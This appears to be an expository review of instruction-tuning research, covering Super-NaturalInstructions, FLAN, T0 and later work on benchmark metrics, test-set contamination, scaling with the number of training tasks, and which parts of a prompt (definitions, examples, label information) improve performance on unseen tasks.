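Wang and colleagues have the model write its answer freely, even for classification tasks. Wei and colleagues, and Sanh, Webson and colleagues, instead compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the permitted labels, so it can't give an invalid answer. Wang and colleagues consider free generation more realistic because it needs no special assumptions about each task. Free generation is also harder, since a model may lose credit for wording the right label differently.

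They report ROUGE-L for everything, although their list of test tasks gives exact match as the usual metric for six of the 12 categories. A single metric avoids a problem that Ye, Lin and Ren (2021), in *CrossFit*, raise about earlier practice. An average of accuracy on some tasks and word overlap on others has no clear meaning. Their own solution is the average relative gain. If b_j is the score on test task j without training on other tasks, a_j is the score with it, and N is the number of test tasks, then

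ARG = (1/N) × Σ (a_j − b_j) / b_j.

In their example, one task improves from 50% to 70%, a relative gain of 40%, and another falls from 40% to 30%, a relative loss of 25%, so the average relative gain is 7.5%. Averaging relative gains makes different metrics easier to combine, but it gives great weight to tasks with low starting scores, since an improvement from 2 to 4 counts as a gain of 100%.

The main evidence for ROUGE-L is its 0.998 correlation with human judgements. Wang and colleagues collected these judgements on 10 random instances from each of 60 English test tasks, so each method's score comes from 600 comparisons with a reference answer. But almost any sensible metric would rank methods correctly if they differed widely in quality, so the correlation is weaker evidence that ROUGE-L can correctly rank two models a point or two apart.

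A model can earn a very high score by copying the input, the weakness that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. One question-rewriting task, described earlier, requires a small change to a question that switches the answer to the other person. In one instance, the question ends "'s day schedule was very chaotic", and the reference changes only "chaotic" to "efficient". A model that copied the question unchanged would match 13 of 14 words and score 93 without doing the task. Question rewriting and grammar correction make up 12 of the 119 English tasks, so this weakness affects about a tenth of the English average.

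### Size and length compared with other collections

Wang and colleagues compare their benchmark with several others. These figures are theirs, except for CrossFit's task count, which comes from Ye and colleagues.

| Collection | Tasks | Instructions | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 62 | 620 | 8.2 |
| Natural-Instructions | 61 | 61 | 134.4 |
| CrossFit | 160 | none | – |
| PromptSource | 176 | 2,052 | 24.8 |
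| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,616 | 1,616 | 56.6 |

Wang and colleagues list 269 tasks for CrossFit instead of 160. CrossFit also tests something slightly different, because its models get no instructions and learn each new task by fine-tuning on a few examples, such as 16 per label.

The task counts aren't directly comparable. FLAN's 62 tasks are 62 datasets, so QASC would count as one task there and as seven in Natural-Instructions. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) also warn in *The Flan Collection* that each research group defines "task" in its own way. Super-NaturalInstructions is certainly the largest of the five, with 26 times as many tasks as FLAN, but it isn't necessarily 26 times as varied.

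The lengths have a similar problem. The figure for Natural-Instructions probably covers three fields of the older schema, not just the definition, and Wang and colleagues describe their own average as words in one place and tokens in another. The difference between one-sentence templates and full definitions is too large for these inconsistencies to explain, but smaller differences may not be real.

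Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is biased towards English and towards short outputs, and suggest that the bias towards short outputs may reflect which tasks are available in the field. The English test set also favours short outputs, with 73 of its 119 tasks in the six categories usually scored by exact match, where most answers are a label or a word. OpenAI's customers, by contrast, mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming.

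### What "unseen" can mean after pretraining

The rule about shared datasets applies only to instruction tuning. Tk-Instruct started from a T5 model pretrained on C4, a 156-billion-token collection of English web pages from April 2019. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) searched C4 for exact copies of test items from well-known datasets, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

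Some of the copies contained only inputs. C4 included about 15% of the sentences from MultiNLI and 6% to 11% of those from RTE, both entailment datasets. Other copies contained reference outputs, which is more serious because a model could reproduce them without doing the task. C4 included 25% of the short reference summaries for TIFU, a dataset of Reddit posts. All three datasets supply test tasks for Super-NaturalInstructions.

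For Tk-Instruct, the risk of contamination still seems moderate. Dodge and colleagues found no case where C4 had picked up a dataset posted online together with its labels, though a search for exact copies misses reworded ones. C4 also predates both instruction collections, so it can't contain their finished instructions.

It is also unclear how much it helps a model to have seen a test input without its label. Wei and colleagues found that FLAN's pretraining text overlapped almost completely with two parts of ANLI, an entailment dataset that is also in the Super-NaturalInstructions test set. They thought this was unlikely to matter, because having processed a passage doesn't reveal whether a new sentence follows from it. That is plausible, but almost no uncontaminated examples were left to test it on. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four pretraining corpora for 82 PromptSource datasets,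 but only for their inputs, partly because labels are hard to search for when the same one may appear as "entailment" in one copy and "0" in another.

Evidence on models from 2023 and earlier suggests that the problem can be serious. According to *Task Contamination* (2023), some models' pretraining data included examples of various tasks. On classification tasks whose examples could not have been in that data, models rarely did significantly better than always giving the most common label.

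Later models may also have been trained directly on the benchmark. Longpre and colleagues count 1,556 Super-NaturalInstructions tasks in the Flan 2022 training collection. Even if every task missing from the collection were a test task, it would still include more than 90 of the benchmark's 154 test tasks. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) notes that the collection's creators removed tasks related to MMLU, a set of exams they wanted to keep for testing. They did not do the same for the Super-NaturalInstructions test tasks, so a model trained on the full collection has already seen most of them.

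Such data now enters training even earlier. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, a subset of Flan made up 5% of the 100 billion tokens in a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning. A "base" model with no instruction tuning may therefore have been trained on tasks of this kind.

Removing exact copies wouldn't solve this. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. Every item in MBPP, a programming benchmark, had at least one semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates of items in a second programming benchmark, and under 1% of those for MBPP.

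Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not trained on. It did not rise on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, but that comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance on the puzzles. The gains also varied between benchmarks. Still, the MuSR result means that a model can improve on unseen instances of a task because it has practised that task. This might count as legitimate learning on an ordinary benchmark, but a test of cross-task generalisation is meant to measure performance on tasks the model has not practised.

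## How well do models perform tasks they were not trained on, and what improves it?

In 2021 and 2022, instruction tuning greatly improved results on unseen tasks, though the tuned models still did worse than models trained on the test tasks. Using more training tasks and larger models helped, but adding more instances of each training task soon stopped helping.

### Natural-Instructions in 2021

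Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned BART-base, a small language model with 140 million parameters, on the training tasks in each of their four splits. One version received full instructions in both training and testing, and another received only the bare inputs. For comparison, they gave the full instructions to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, without training it further. The scores are ROUGE-L:

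| Training tasks | BART, no instructions | BART, full instructions | GPT-3, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 13 | 32 | 24 |
| No question generation | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| Nothing from QASC | 37 | 51 | 22 |
| Everything except QASC question writing | 20 | 56 | 33 |

Instructions improved BART's score in every split. Mishra and colleagues report a 19% improvement on the random split, but the reported score rises from 13 to 32, which is 19 points and more than double. The 13 may also be a mistake, because BART's scores without instructions in the six task categories average 15.5, while the other averages in the same table match their category scores. If the category scores are right, the improvement was about 16 points.

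More than half of the gain from full instructions came from classification, where BART's score rose from 0 to 52. Bare inputs don't show which labels the task allows, so a score of zero without instructions is unsurprising. Question generation rose from 26 to 46 and answer generation from 6 to 25. Full instructions added at most four points in the other three categories, including verification, which stayed at 7.

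Mishra and colleagues also trained a separate BART model on each task to estimate roughly what was achievable. These models averaged 66, so instructions closed a little over a third of the gap between a model without instructions and one trained on the task. In a sample of the remaining errors on QASC question writing, 47% were vague or nonsensical questions. For example, from the fact that graduations are used for measuring the volume of substances, BART generated the question "How many substances are there in volume?"

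The splits have different test tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But GPT-3, which was not trained on either split, scored 33 on question generation in both the random split and the split with no question generation in training. The two sets of test tasks were therefore probably about equally hard. BART scored 46 in the random split and only 17 in the other, so much of its success at writing questions for an unseen task must have come from practice at writing questions for other tasks.

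BART beat GPT-3, a model over 1,000 times its size, on three of the four splits, but this is weak evidence against GPT-3. Mishra and colleagues limited outputs to 16 tokens, which would cut off many longer answers, and GPT-3 also leads on the random split when the prompt leaves out the negative examples. They also used a version of GPT-3 called "davinci-instruct", whose name suggests that OpenAI had already given it some training on instructions, so it may not be a fair example of an untuned model.

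### Super-NaturalInstructions in 2022

Wang and colleagues gave every model Tk-Instruct's default prompt, with a definition and two positive examples. They compared the models with two strategies that involve no attempt at the task, copying the test input and copying the output of a random example. To estimate an upper limit, they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 instances of each test task. These are the ROUGE-L scores:

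| Method | Parameters | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the test input | – | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| Copying an example's output | – | 28.5 | 50.3 |
| T5, not instruction-tuned | 11 billion | 30.2 | – |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 | – |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| mTk-Instruct | 13 billion | 57.1 | 66.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 | – |
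| Supervised training on the test tasks | 11 or 13 billion | 74.3 | 94.0 |

Copying an example's output scores fairly well on the English tasks because many of them are classification, where a copied label is right about as often as a random guess. Before instruction tuning, T5 scored hardly better than copying. The tuned model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0, closing nearly three-quarters of the gap between untuned T5 and the model trained on the test tasks. Human judges rated Tk-Instruct's output at least as good as the reference answer in 77% of cases.

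Tk-Instruct also beat InstructGPT by 9.9 points with about a sixteenth of the parameters. This may be partly because Tk-Instruct's training instructions used the same schema and template as the test, whereas InstructGPT had trained mostly on customers' requests. Wang and colleagues suspect that T0 scored low partly because its training prompts differed too much in style from theirs. Some of the test tasks may have been in InstructGPT's training data, which OpenAI did not publish, and that would have given InstructGPT an advantage.

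Cross-task generalisation was much weaker in other languages than in English, at least on the narrow set of non-English tasks tested. mTk-Instruct, the multilingual version of Tk-Instruct, covered 36% of the distance between the scores from copying an example's output and from supervised training, whereas Tk-Instruct covered 73% of it in English. mTk-Instruct's raw score was higher, at 66.1 against 62.0, but most of the non-English tasks are cause-and-effect classification, so copying already scores 50.3. GPT-3 and InstructGPT beat that by 1.0 and 2.5 points.

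### FLAN and T0

The main tests of FLAN and T0, both published in the autumn of 2021, were harder in one respect, because the prompts contained an instruction but no solved examples. This is called zero-shot testing, while testing with solved examples in the prompt is called few-shot.

Wei and colleagues held out one of their 12 clusters of datasets at a time and trained a new copy of the model on the others, so "FLAN" refers to several models. They also left out training clusters too similar to the held-out one. For example, a model tested on natural language inference did not train on paraphrase detection. Each dataset supplied up to 30,000 training examples, each written in a randomly chosen template.

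FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10 of them. For these counts, Wei and colleagues used whichever template had done best on separate development data, so a typical instruction would do somewhat worse.

The benefit was large for natural language inference and question answering, but FLAN beat its untuned version on only three of seven tasks in commonsense reasoning and coreference. In these tasks the model finishes a sentence or paragraph, which it had already learned to do in pretraining. Wei and colleagues conclude that an instruction is largely redundant in such cases.

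Sanh, Webson and colleagues tested this idea on T0. On HellaSwag, a dataset in which the model chooses the best continuation of a short text, removing the instructions raised T0's median accuracy from 33.65% to 57.93%. An instruction can evidently lower accuracy when the task is simply to continue a text. On Winogrande, however, removing the instructions made little difference, so redundancy doesn't explain every weak result.

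T0 started from a T5 model with 11 billion parameters. T5 was pretrained to fill gaps in a text, so the researchers chose a version with extra training in continuing text. They trained it on 39 datasets, with about eight templates each on average, and tested it on 11 datasets from the four excluded task types. T0 beat the untuned model on all 11 and matched or beat GPT-3, which has 16 times as many parameters, on 9.

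The comparison with GPT-3 probably understates T0's advantage, because T0's score on each dataset is the median over all its templates, whereas GPT-3's comes from a single prompt. Sanh, Webson and colleagues believe that prompt was the best its developers had found. T0 was also tested on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual and difficult tasks such as logic puzzles. At least one of three T0 versions beat all of Google's untuned comparison models on 13 of these tasks, though testing three versions made it more likely that one would.

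T0 did better than FLAN on two of the six datasets used to compare them, about the same on two and worse on two. T0 had less than a tenth of FLAN's parameters.

These experiments support the results on the two Natural-Instructions benchmarks, using different models, datasets, instruction styles and ways of scoring classification. The benefits of instruction tuning are therefore unlikely to come only from scoring with ROUGE-L or from using one schema.

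### More tasks or more instances

Wang and colleagues varied the number of training tasks while testing on the same English tasks. They found that the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tasks:

score ≈ a + b × log₂(number of training tasks)

Here a and b are constants, and each doubling of the number of tasks adds b points. In their results, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 48.4 after training on 128 tasks and 54.3 after training on all 757. That is a gain of 5.9 points over about 2.6 doublings, so b is roughly 2.3.

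Progress is steady, but each similar gain requires doubling the number of tasks. If the same rate applied to the 11-billion-parameter model, which was 12.3 points below supervised training, closing the gap would take more than five further doublings, or about 30,000 tasks. This is only an illustration, since it assumes that a smaller model's trend would continue far beyond the tested range.

The other groups found an effect in the same direction on a smaller scale. Wei and colleagues held out three clusters and added seven others to the training data one at a time. Average performance rose with each addition except sentiment analysis and was still rising at the end. Sanh, Webson and colleagues increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55, and the median score rose both times on all five datasets that were still unseen.

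More instances per task made much less difference. Performance levelled off at about 64 instances per training task, or roughly 48,000 of the collection's 5 million instances across 757 tasks. Wang and colleagues warn that using many more would lengthen training and could make the model overfit to the training tasks.

This differs from ordinary supervised learning, where the model is tested on the same task it was trained on and more instances usually help. A thousand extra film reviews would make a model better at judging film reviews but would do little to help it follow the definition of a different task. Training on another task gives it practice with a new definition and a new relation between input and output.

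An experiment by Mishra and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained BART on different numbers of tasks, drew five random samples of tasks for each number, and tested the models on six unseen tasks, one per category. Training on more tasks improved BART's performance only when it was given instructions describing what to do.

Evidence is mixed on whether training with more templates per dataset helps. Even one template per dataset could make T0 substantially better than the untuned model. Using an average of 5.7 templates raised the median score on 8 of the 11 test datasets, and adding templates that changed the task, such as writing a question for a given answer, raised it further on 9 of them. Wei and colleagues, however, found almost no effect from using more templates. Sanh, Webson and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their T0 templates were more varied in length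 and style, but they did not test this.

### Larger models

Wang and colleagues also trained Tk-Instruct from five sizes of T5. Again, the score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Training on more tasks could partly make up for a smaller model. T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters, scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, nearly matching the 48.4 scored by the 3-billion-parameter version, which is about four times as large but was trained on 128 tasks.

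The results for FLAN were different. Wei and colleagues tried instruction tuning on models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. It made the two largest better at unseen tasks and the other three worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may use up a small model's capacity and leave none for following instructions in general.

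That can't be a general rule about small models. T0's training improved a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, and the smaller Tk-Instruct models handled far more than 40 tasks. The improvement in BART is weaker evidence, because Mishra and colleagues compared it with a version trained without instructions rather than with an untuned model.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues offer two other explanations, the varied style of their templates and T5's pretraining. T5 first learned to fill gaps in text, whereas FLAN's underlying model learned only to predict the next token. The two projects differed in many other ways, and neither group ran an experiment that could separate these causes, such as training both kinds of model on the same prompts.

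### Variety with a fixed amount of data

On a real benchmark, adding tasks usually also adds data and changes the mix of subjects. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) avoided this in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* by using an artificial problem they could fully control. Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another. The model is given a rule and an input, and must replace only the first match. With the rule "an → o", "banana" becomes "boana".

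The researchers trained small models from scratch, using the architecture of GPT-2. The total was always about a million examples, so a larger number of rules meant fewer examples of each one. If I is the number of rules and S the number of inputs per rule, then

I × S = 1,000,000.

In a test on 100,000 examples with new rules, models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised, even with thousands of training examples of each rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more rules always did, even when each rule had only a handful of examples. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules.

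Training on many rules was not enough if they were all of one type. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models only on strings with a restricted pattern, such as repeated letters ("aaabbbccc"), repeated groups ("abcabc") or mirrored groups ("abccba"). A model trained on one type could apply new rules of that type, but its accuracy on less restricted strings was zero. Training on both repeated letters and repeated groups didn't help. Models trained on all three types generalised to less restricted strings if they had seen enough rules.

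Variety in the training inputs also mattered. The researchers tested models on inputs in which the string to be replaced occurred between 1 and 20 times. A model trained on 1,000 rules was right 41% of the time when every training input had one occurrence, and 94% of the time when the training inputs had a mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 occurrences. A model trained on only 200 rules scored zero in both cases.

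Real collections rarely have the same number of examples for every instruction, so Zhang and colleagues also trained models on data in which some rules were common and others very rare. The imbalance badly affected models trained on 1,000 rules but made little difference with 10,000 or more. This is probably because a model learns little from a rule it rarely sees, so an uneven mix has fewer useful rules than its total number of rules.

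They also tested a pretrained model, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. In 40% of the training cases, the word was absent and the right answer was to return the sentence unchanged. After training on few instructions, the model handled only these easy cases. With more instructions, it learned the full operation. With 9,000 instructions, the researchers could halve the data without hurting performance if they removed examples evenly.

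These experiments give the clearest evidence that variety itself helps, because the amount of data stayed the same. But the unseen tasks were very similar to the training tasks. Replacing "an" with "o" and replacing "xy" with "q" are arguably two versions of one task, so the model learned replacement in general. Moving between them is a much smaller step than moving from sentiment classification to correcting grammar. The figure of 400 applies to this problem and these models, and can't be used to estimate how many tasks an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset needs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out natural language and the knowledge gained in pretraining.

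The abrupt change also contrasts with the gradual improvement that Wang and colleagues found. A model may learn some skills quite suddenly but at different points, which would make an average over 119 tasks rise smoothly. Their published averages aren't enough to confirm this.

### Choosing the right tasks

Suvarna, Phan and colleagues (2026) found in *SUPERNOVA* that the choice of training tasks can matter more than the number. They used tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions to improve reasoning in Qwen3-0.6B, a 2025 model with 600 million parameters that had already been instruction-tuned.

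Their method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works differently from the training of Tk-Instruct. The model isn't shown a reference answer to imitate. It makes several attempts at a question, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The training signal for attempt i, called its advantage, is its reward minus the average reward of all G attempts:

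A_i = r_i − (1/G) × Σ r_j.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each incorrect one has −0.25. Training makes the correct attempts more probable and the incorrect ones less probable. If all eight are correct or all eight are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Suvarna and colleagues therefore removed questions that the model had answered correctly in all eight trial attempts or in none.

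Many of the original tasks have open-ended answers that a program can't check. The researchers used one language model to identify tasks suitable for reasoning, randomly sampled 83 of them, and used a second model to rewrite the instances as questions with checkable answers. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-0.6B on each task, using 500 questions and 250 training steps each time.

The test was a small version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which has 23 types of difficult reasoning problem. The score was pass@8, the share of problems for which at least one of eight attempts is correct. Training on the best single task, deciding whether a statement supports or undermines a claim, gave a score of 21.5%. Training on the worst, choosing the right ending for a story, gave 13.9%. Several tasks made the model worse than it had been before training.

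Most scores were much closer together than the two extremes, with a standard deviation of 1.92 points, and the highest of the 83 scores probably reflects some luck. It was hard to predict which tasks would help. Neither their similarity to the test problems nor their difficulty for the untrained model predicted this well.

Suvarna and colleagues then mixed the best tasks in two ways. They either took the top tasks by overall score or took the top tasks for each of the 23 problem types and combined the lists. These are the pass@8 scores:

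| Selection | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 4 | Top 8 | Top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 21.5 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 17.0 | 18.3 |
| For each problem type | 18.3 | 22.8 | 18.7 | 18.0 | 20.2 |

With either method, taking the top 4, 8 or 16 was worse than taking the top 2. This seems to contradict the finding that more training tasks improve generalisation, but the experiments differ in several important ways.

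Wang and colleagues added tasks at random, so the average quality of the tasks should have stayed roughly constant as more were added. Suvarna and colleagues added them in order of rank, so each new task had done worse on its own than those already in the mix. They also kept the total at 500 questions, so a mix of sixteen tasks had only about 31 questions per task, about half the number at which Tk-Instruct's performance levelled off.

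The models also had different things to learn. T5 had no instruction tuning before Wang and colleagues trained it, so a wide range of tasks could teach it to follow instructions. Qwen3 could already follow instructions, and Suvarna and colleagues wanted to improve its reasoning on particular kinds of problem. A task that helps with one of these purposes may not help with the other.

The best mix contained 31 tasks. "Top 2" in the second row means the top two tasks for each problem type, which came to 31 after removing duplicates, compared with 16 when only the top task for each type was used. The 31 tasks scored 22.8, while the 16 best tasks by overall score reached 18.3. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results on restricted strings, where more rules helped only if the training data included enough different types. A good selection needs to cover the relevant skills, and adding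 tasks can help with that but doesn't guarantee it.

Suvarna and colleagues built their final dataset from these 31 tasks and tested it on four other benchmarks, again using pass@8:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 55.3 | 56.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 52.4 | 81.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 34.4 | 49.4 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.9 | 71.4 |
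| Average | 53.5 | 64.6 |

Nearly two-thirds of the average gain comes from BIG-Bench Hard, an easier relative of the benchmark the researchers used to select the tasks. Most of the rest comes from logic puzzles, which also appear in that benchmark. The model's scores on exam questions and mathematics hardly changed. The training clearly improved the kinds of reasoning it was selected for, but these results show little sign of broader improvement.

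Pass@8 also rewards guessing on multiple-choice questions. Eight random guesses will include the right answer 57% of the time if a question has ten options, as most in MMLU-Pro do, and almost always if it is a yes-or-no question. Some of the gain on BIG-Bench Hard could therefore come from more varied or better-formatted answers. But this can't fully explain SUPERNOVA's success, because the model also improved on the main part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which the researchers did not use to select tasks. Its single-attempt score there was 42% higher with SUPERNOVA than with the best competing dataset.

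### The benchmark in 2026

Super-NaturalInstructions is still used, but now mostly as a source of training data or a test of training methods. In *SkillSmith*, Dery, Tjandra and colleagues (2026) used 875 of its tasks to develop a method for combining skills a model has learned separately. When they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on each of ten held-out tasks, the three best methods gave almost the same results.

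Dery and colleagues suggest two reasons for their result. The tasks have about 1,000 instances each, which is enough for most methods to do well, and many are "arguably trivial for contemporary base language models", such as sentiment classification and joining characters together. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't measure how many tasks current models can do. Differences between the methods were larger on a multilingual exam benchmark, which is harder and has less data.

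Recent scores for some tasks in the collection come from models trained on those tasks, so they don't measure how well models perform tasks they were not trained on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned six models from 2024 and 2025, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, on 15 of the tasks. When the models trained on all 15 together, their average ROUGE scores were between about 50 and 57, depending on the model and training method. These are lower than Tk-Instruct's 62.0 in 2022, even though the newer models had trained on the tasks they were tested on. This doesn't mean that the newer models are worse, because the two sets of tasks differ and ROUGE scores reveal little about ability unless models are compared on the same tasks.

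In the same experiments, all six models did slightly worse with a standard fine-tuning method when trained on the 15 tasks together than when trained on each one separately, losing 0.2 to 1.7 points. A new method that separates the model's adjustable parts turned this loss into a gain of 0.5 to 0.9 points. The loss is also consistent with the 2022 results on the number of tasks, because training on many tasks can make a model slightly worse at each of them while improving its performance on tasks it wasn't trained on.

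None of these 2026 papers repeats the original test on 119 unseen English tasks. A very high score on that test would now be hard to interpret, because most of its tasks have been in a public training collection since 2023.

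## Which parts of the prompt do the work?

In the early experiments, definitions helped most with classification tasks, and examples helped most with question-writing tasks. How much each part helps also depends on the rest of the prompt, because a definition and a few examples often give the same information. Researchers study these effects mainly by ablation, which means removing one part and measuring how far the score falls. Some retrain the model on prompts without that part, which also changes what the model learns, while others change only the test prompt.

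### Different parts for different tasks

Mishra and colleagues retrained BART-base on several subsets of the fields in Natural-Instructions. The scores below are ROUGE-L on the 12 test tasks of the random split. "Command" is the one-sentence field that their schema calls the prompt.

| Fields in the instruction | Question generation | Answer generation | Classification | Incorrect answers | Text modification | Verification | Average |
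|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 6 | 0 | 21 | 33 | 7 | 13 |
| Positive examples only | 55 | 6 | 18 | 25 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Command | 27 | 22 | 7 | 22 | 34 | 9 | 20 |
| Command, definition | 35 | 24 | 50 | 25 | 36 | 7 | 30 |
| Command, things to avoid | 33 | 24 | 4 | 24 | 58 | 9 | 25 |
| Command, emphasis and caution | 38 | 23 | 16 | 26 | 49 | 3 | 26 |
| Command, positive examples | 53 | 22 | 14 | 25 | 17 | 7 | 23 |
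| Command, definition, positive examples | 51 | 23 | 56 | 25 | 37 | 6 | 33 |
| Full instruction | 46 | 25 | 52 | 25 | 35 | 7 | 32 |

Adding the definition raised the classification score from 7 to 50, while adding positive examples raised it only to 14. The definition normally gives the labels and their meanings, and Mishra and colleagues suggest that a few examples can't easily define a class. Examples helped more with question generation, probably because a model can imitate the form of a question after seeing a few. They raised the score from 27 to 53, while the definition raised it only to 35.

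Answer generation needed little more than the command, which raised the score from 6 to 22. No combination of fields scored above 25.

In text modification, including the things to avoid in the prompt raised the score from 34 to 58, but including positive examples halved it to 17. The full instruction, which has both, scored 35, so the examples may have cancelled most of the benefit of the things to avoid. These figures are uncertain because each category has only two test tasks, and a model can score well on small edits by copying its input.

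People's preferences partly matched BART's results. When Mishra and colleagues asked annotators which fields were useful, the annotators chose the definition for classification and the things to avoid for text modification. Those fields also gave BART its largest gains in the two categories.

In the published version of this table, the bracketed gains for BART are percentage gains over the command alone, not absolute gains over no instructions as the caption states. The +50 for the definition, for example, is a rise in the average from 20 to 30, which is 10 points or 50%. The +11 for GPT-3, however, is an absolute difference from BART's score without instructions.

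### Negative examples and explanations

The annotators also found negative examples useful for question generation because they show common mistakes, but the models did better without them. When Mishra and colleagues removed the negative examples from the full instruction, BART's score on the random split rose from 32 to 35. On three other splits, it rose by two points, rose by one point and stayed the same.

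Removing negative examples from the prompt raised GPT-3's score from 24 to 44 and moved it from 8 points behind BART to 9 points ahead. Which of the two models scores higher can therefore depend on a single field of the prompt.

Mishra and colleagues think that fine-tuning partly taught BART to deal with negative examples, whereas GPT-3 was not fine-tuned on this format. A negative example has an input and an output just like a positive one, so a model that continues patterns may imitate the mistake. Removing the negative examples may also have made room for more positive ones, because the prompts contained as many examples as would fit.

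Negative examples did no harm in a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues. A 3-billion-parameter T5 trained and tested with a definition and two positive examples scored 54.3. Adding two negative examples gave the same score, although Wang and colleagues write that negative examples help "a little bit". Adding explanations of the examples as well lowered the score to 52.6. They suggest that larger models might benefit from explanations, but they did not test this.

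### Definitions, examples or both

In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues compared definitions with positive examples. They trained a separate model on each prompt format and tested every model on every format. The table below shows some of their ROUGE-L scores. The "task name" is a short string containing the dataset's name and the task's category.

| Format in training | Tested with task name | Tested with definition | Tested with two examples | Tested with definition and two examples |
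|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task name | 21.2 | 33.3 | 23.0 | 33.7 |
| Definition | 17.3 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 12.7 | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Definition and two examples | 12.4 | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

When the training and test formats matched, the task name alone scored 21.2, worse than the 28.5 from copying the output of a random example. A definition scored 45.0, about the same as a single example (43.9). Among matched formats without negative examples, a definition with two examples scored highest, at 54.3.

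Definitions and examples partly substitute for each other. Adding a definition raised the score by 8.5 points when the prompt had one example, 5.0 when it had two and 3.7 when it had four. When the prompt already had a definition, the first example added 7.4 points and the second added 1.9. Going from two examples to four lowered the score slightly, from 54.3 to 53.5.

The model also has to learn how to use each part. A model trained only on definitions scored 36.4 when tested with two examples and no definition, compared with 49.3 for a model trained on examples. The gap was larger in the opposite case, where a model trained only on examples and tested with definitions scored 22.4, less than half the score of a model trained on definitions. The model trained on both lost little when given only one part, scoring 42.1 with definitions alone and 49.0 with examples alone.

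However, the model trained only on examples improved from 49.3 to 52.3 when the test prompt had a definition as well as examples. It could apparently use some of the information in a definition without having trained on any, as long as examples showed the form of the answer.

These results make it harder to compare models from different projects. A low score may mean that a model can't do the task, or only that it was trained on a different format. This supports Wang and colleagues' suspicion that the style of their prompts put T0 at a disadvantage.

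### Which sentences of a definition matter

A definition contains several kinds of information, and removing all of it can't show which kind was useful. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, therefore divided the English definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions into eight types of content. The examples here are invented:

| Type of content | Example |
|---|---|
| Input content | "You will read a film review." |
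| Additional input content | "Some reviews contain spelling mistakes." |
| Action content | "Write a short title for the review." |
| Input mention | "the review", within that instruction |
| Output content | "a short title", within that instruction |
| Additional output content | "The title should have at most ten words." |
| Label list | "Answer 'Yes' or 'No'." |
| Label definition | "'Yes' means that the reviewer recommends the film." |

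Three of the researchers labelled the definitions of all 757 training tasks and 119 test tasks by hand. On 150 definitions that all three labelled, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

They then removed one type of content from every definition, retrained the model and tested it on definitions missing the same type. They tested on 76 tasks held out of the training set and averaged the results over three runs. Every prompt kept its two positive examples, even when the definition was gone.

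The largest model was T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters. Its ROUGE-L scores were:

| Definition given to the model | Share of text kept | All tasks | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 53.6 | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| None | 0% | 44.3 | 55.6 | 36.0 |
| Words in shuffled order | 100% | 48.6 | 64.1 | 37.3 |
| Metadata and label set | – | 53.2 | 73.4 | 39.2 |
| No additional input or output details | 56% | 52.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 |
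| No input descriptions | 67% | 51.6 | 64.9 | 41.9 |
| No label list | 92% | 46.3 | 60.5 | 36.1 |
| No label definitions | 89% | 47.3 | 61.3 | 37.0 |
| No label information | 80% | 43.9 | 55.3 | 35.5 |

Label information made up only a fifth of the text, but removing it hurt performance as much as removing the whole definition. The additional details made up 44% of the text but added only 1.4 points.

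Shuffling the words preserved nearly half the benefit of the full definition. The share was larger in classification than in generation, which would make sense if classification models get much of their help from label names, since shuffling leaves these intact. This result doesn't settle whether using label names counts as understanding an instruction.

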